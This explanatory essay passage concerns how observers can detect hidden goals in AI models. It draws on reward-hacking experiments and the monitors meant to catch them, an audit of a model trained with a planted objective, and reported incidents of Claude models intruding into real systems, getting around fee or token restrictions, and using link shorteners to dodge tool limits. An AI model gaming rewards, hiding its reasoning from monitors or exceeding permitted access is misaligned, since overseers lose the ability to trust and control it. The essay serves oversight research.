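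The backdoor game gives more reason for hope, because although stronger models were better at producing a hidden fault that worked, their working faults were no more likely to escape notice. So they were mainly better at programming, not at hiding what they were doing. The researchers note that these faults were often obvious to people, so the result may not hold for subtler ones.

### Larger monitors and stronger models

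A model that learns by trial and error may find a way to earn its reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The model appears to be trying to solve the problem, but it has learned to satisfy the checker, and these two aims then lead to different behaviour.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) produced such models on purpose in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. In one set of mathematics problems, they disguised the correct answer as the problem's identification number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. The models learned to use both loopholes, usually without mentioning them. Some wrote out a sensible solution and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

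The researchers could tell which answers were hacks because they had built the loopholes. To find out whether a model was copying the identification number, for example, they replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the answer right. This is a good way to separate two candidate aims, even for an observer who can't solve the problem, but the observer has to suspect the right loophole first.

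An observer who doesn't know where to look can use another model to read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Wang and colleagues tested monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight hacking models. Larger monitors caught more hacking in every case, though the largest was not much better than the middle one. Stronger hacking models were harder to catch because their written reasoning was better, which made it look more like an honest solution.

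The largest monitors were much bigger than the models they watched, so this experiment tested stronger observers on weaker agents, and the observers still missed a good deal. The result doesn't show which side would gain if both kinds of model grew at the same rate, but it suggests that an observer can't count on catching up by making the monitor five times as large.

Wang and colleagues' own method tests how early a model can give its answer, without reading the reasoning. It cuts the reasoning short at various points, makes the model answer at once, and records how often it would earn the reward. A model that has copied the answer can give it almost immediately, however long its explanation is, while an honest solver usually needs most of its reasoning first. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used. A model that would earn the reward 80 per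 cent of the time at every cut scores 0.8, and one that would earn nothing until the last tenth of its reasoning scores at most 0.1.

The method flags a model's answer when the answer's score is above the same model's average before training. In one comparison on mathematics problems, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was close to a perfect 1. A monitor reading the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, the method scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

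A weaker observer can use this method without understanding the solution. It shows that the model needed less thought than its explanation implies, but not why, since a model that finds a problem easy may also write more than it needs to. The method also assumes that the model wasn't already cheating before training, and it works only where the reasoning helps produce the answer.

### Audits for planted objectives

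Alignment auditors face a wider question, since they don't know in advance what kind of aim they are looking for. In 2025, researchers led by Anthropic published the best-known test of such an audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. This included things that only a flawed reward model would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

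Three of the four teams found the model's aim. They had access to its weights and training data, and they used a mixture of prompting, searches of the training data and examination of features inside the network. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model. This fits the theory, because several aims can produce the same conversation while leaving different traces in the weights or training data. But one model and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of the teams' skill or luck.

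The audit shows that people can identify an unfamiliar aim in a language model, which no chess experiment could show. It is weaker evidence about whether observers can do so when the model is more capable than they are. The auditors were AI researchers, and the model wasn't clearly more capable than they were at anything that mattered for the investigation. It also had no long experience of hiding its aim from less capable people.

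The organisers also knew which teams were right, because they had planted the aim. In the study of language models as sellers, the economists likewise knew each seller's objective from its instructions. Outside an experiment, nobody could tell a team that the plausible aim it had found was wrong. A planted aim must also be one that researchers can think of and describe, which may make it easier to recognise than one nobody intended.

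A complete test would include models with no planted aim. An auditor who always reports a hidden aim would score well if every model had one, but would raise mostly false alarms if hidden aims were rare.

### Explaining incidents afterwards

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic investigated models in which nobody had planted an aim. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which versions of its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a configuration error.

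Even finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases, and later discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

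Finding all four again is weak evidence that the search worked, because a search that catches only 80 per cent of incidents would find all four 41 per cent of the time. The reviewer was also a version of the model under investigation, so it wasn't a weaker observer, and it might have shared the blind spots of the models it was checking.

Anthropic identified two recurring problems, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* explains biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively to reach whatever conclusion allows the work to continue, and recklessness as being willing to cause harm in single-minded pursuit of the assigned task.

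In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, biased reasoning is mainly a fault in the planner and recklessness is mainly a fact about what the agent values, but either could lead to the same intrusion. A model that cares about avoiding harm might break into a real system because it has convinced itself that the system is simulated, while a model that doesn't care might break in knowing that the system is real. The intrusion could also come from an ordinary false belief, because the testers had told the models that nothing they could reach was real.

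The written reasoning helps to choose between these explanations. According to Security Affairs, an older Claude model recognised that it had found a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. It assumed it had permission to attack because it could reach the system from the test network, and it stopped only when researchers told it clearly that it had no authorisation. Another model first thought it was on a simulated internet, but revised this view when it recognised a real company's name and treated the company as out of bounds.

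The second model's behaviour is hard to reconcile with indifference to real harm, because its actions changed when its belief did. The first model's behaviour is more ambiguous. A model that honestly misunderstood what it was permitted to do would have stopped when corrected, but so would one that wanted to finish the task and stopped only when it had no excuse left to continue. An observer who saw only the network traffic could not have drawn even this limited distinction.

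Written reasoning can mislead too. The mathematics models wrote plausible solutions to hide that they had copied the answer. The phrase "biased reasoning" implies that the reasons in the transcript were not entirely the reasons for the act. Investigators who accept this can't also assume that the transcript's other statements about motive are accurate.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, deals with milder cases. It divides them into four groups:

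- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less serious than the earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

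The four groups classify the model's actions rather than its aims, which is probably safer. Getting past a fee or a limit on fetching pages would help with almost any task that requires data, so it is weak evidence of what the model ultimately values. The simplest explanation is that Claude wanted to complete its assignment and gave the restriction too little weight, but it might also have treated the restriction as a technical obstacle rather than a prohibition.

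Those two explanations predict different behaviour in a new test. Investigators could give the model the same task and state plainly that the restriction is deliberate and must stand. A model that had misunderstood the restriction should now comply, while one that gives too little weight to restrictions should sometimes still violate it. The test requires the model to treat the situation as real, because a model that has the goal of looking obedient has a reason to behave well when it detects a test. Attributing a motive after an incident is much more useful when it leads to a prediction that could fail.

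A single test would not be enough to detect misbehaviour reliably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers another hacking exercise, in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If each run carries the same risk, an evaluator who ran the exercise ten times would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing no such actions.

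The variation also makes it hard to say what the model's goal was. The same model, with the same assignment, stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs. A fixed desire to break the rules explains this poorly, unless the opportunity arose only in some runs. A strong desire to finish the task, with a weaker and less consistent concern for its limits, would explain it better, and so would beliefs about what is real or permitted that vary from run to run.

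Investigators at the company that built a model may also prefer to explain its behaviour by a planning error rather than a bad goal, since an error sounds easier to fix. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four earlier incidents. An outside investigator can correct for the company's interests, but still has to infer the motive from the same actions and written reasoning.
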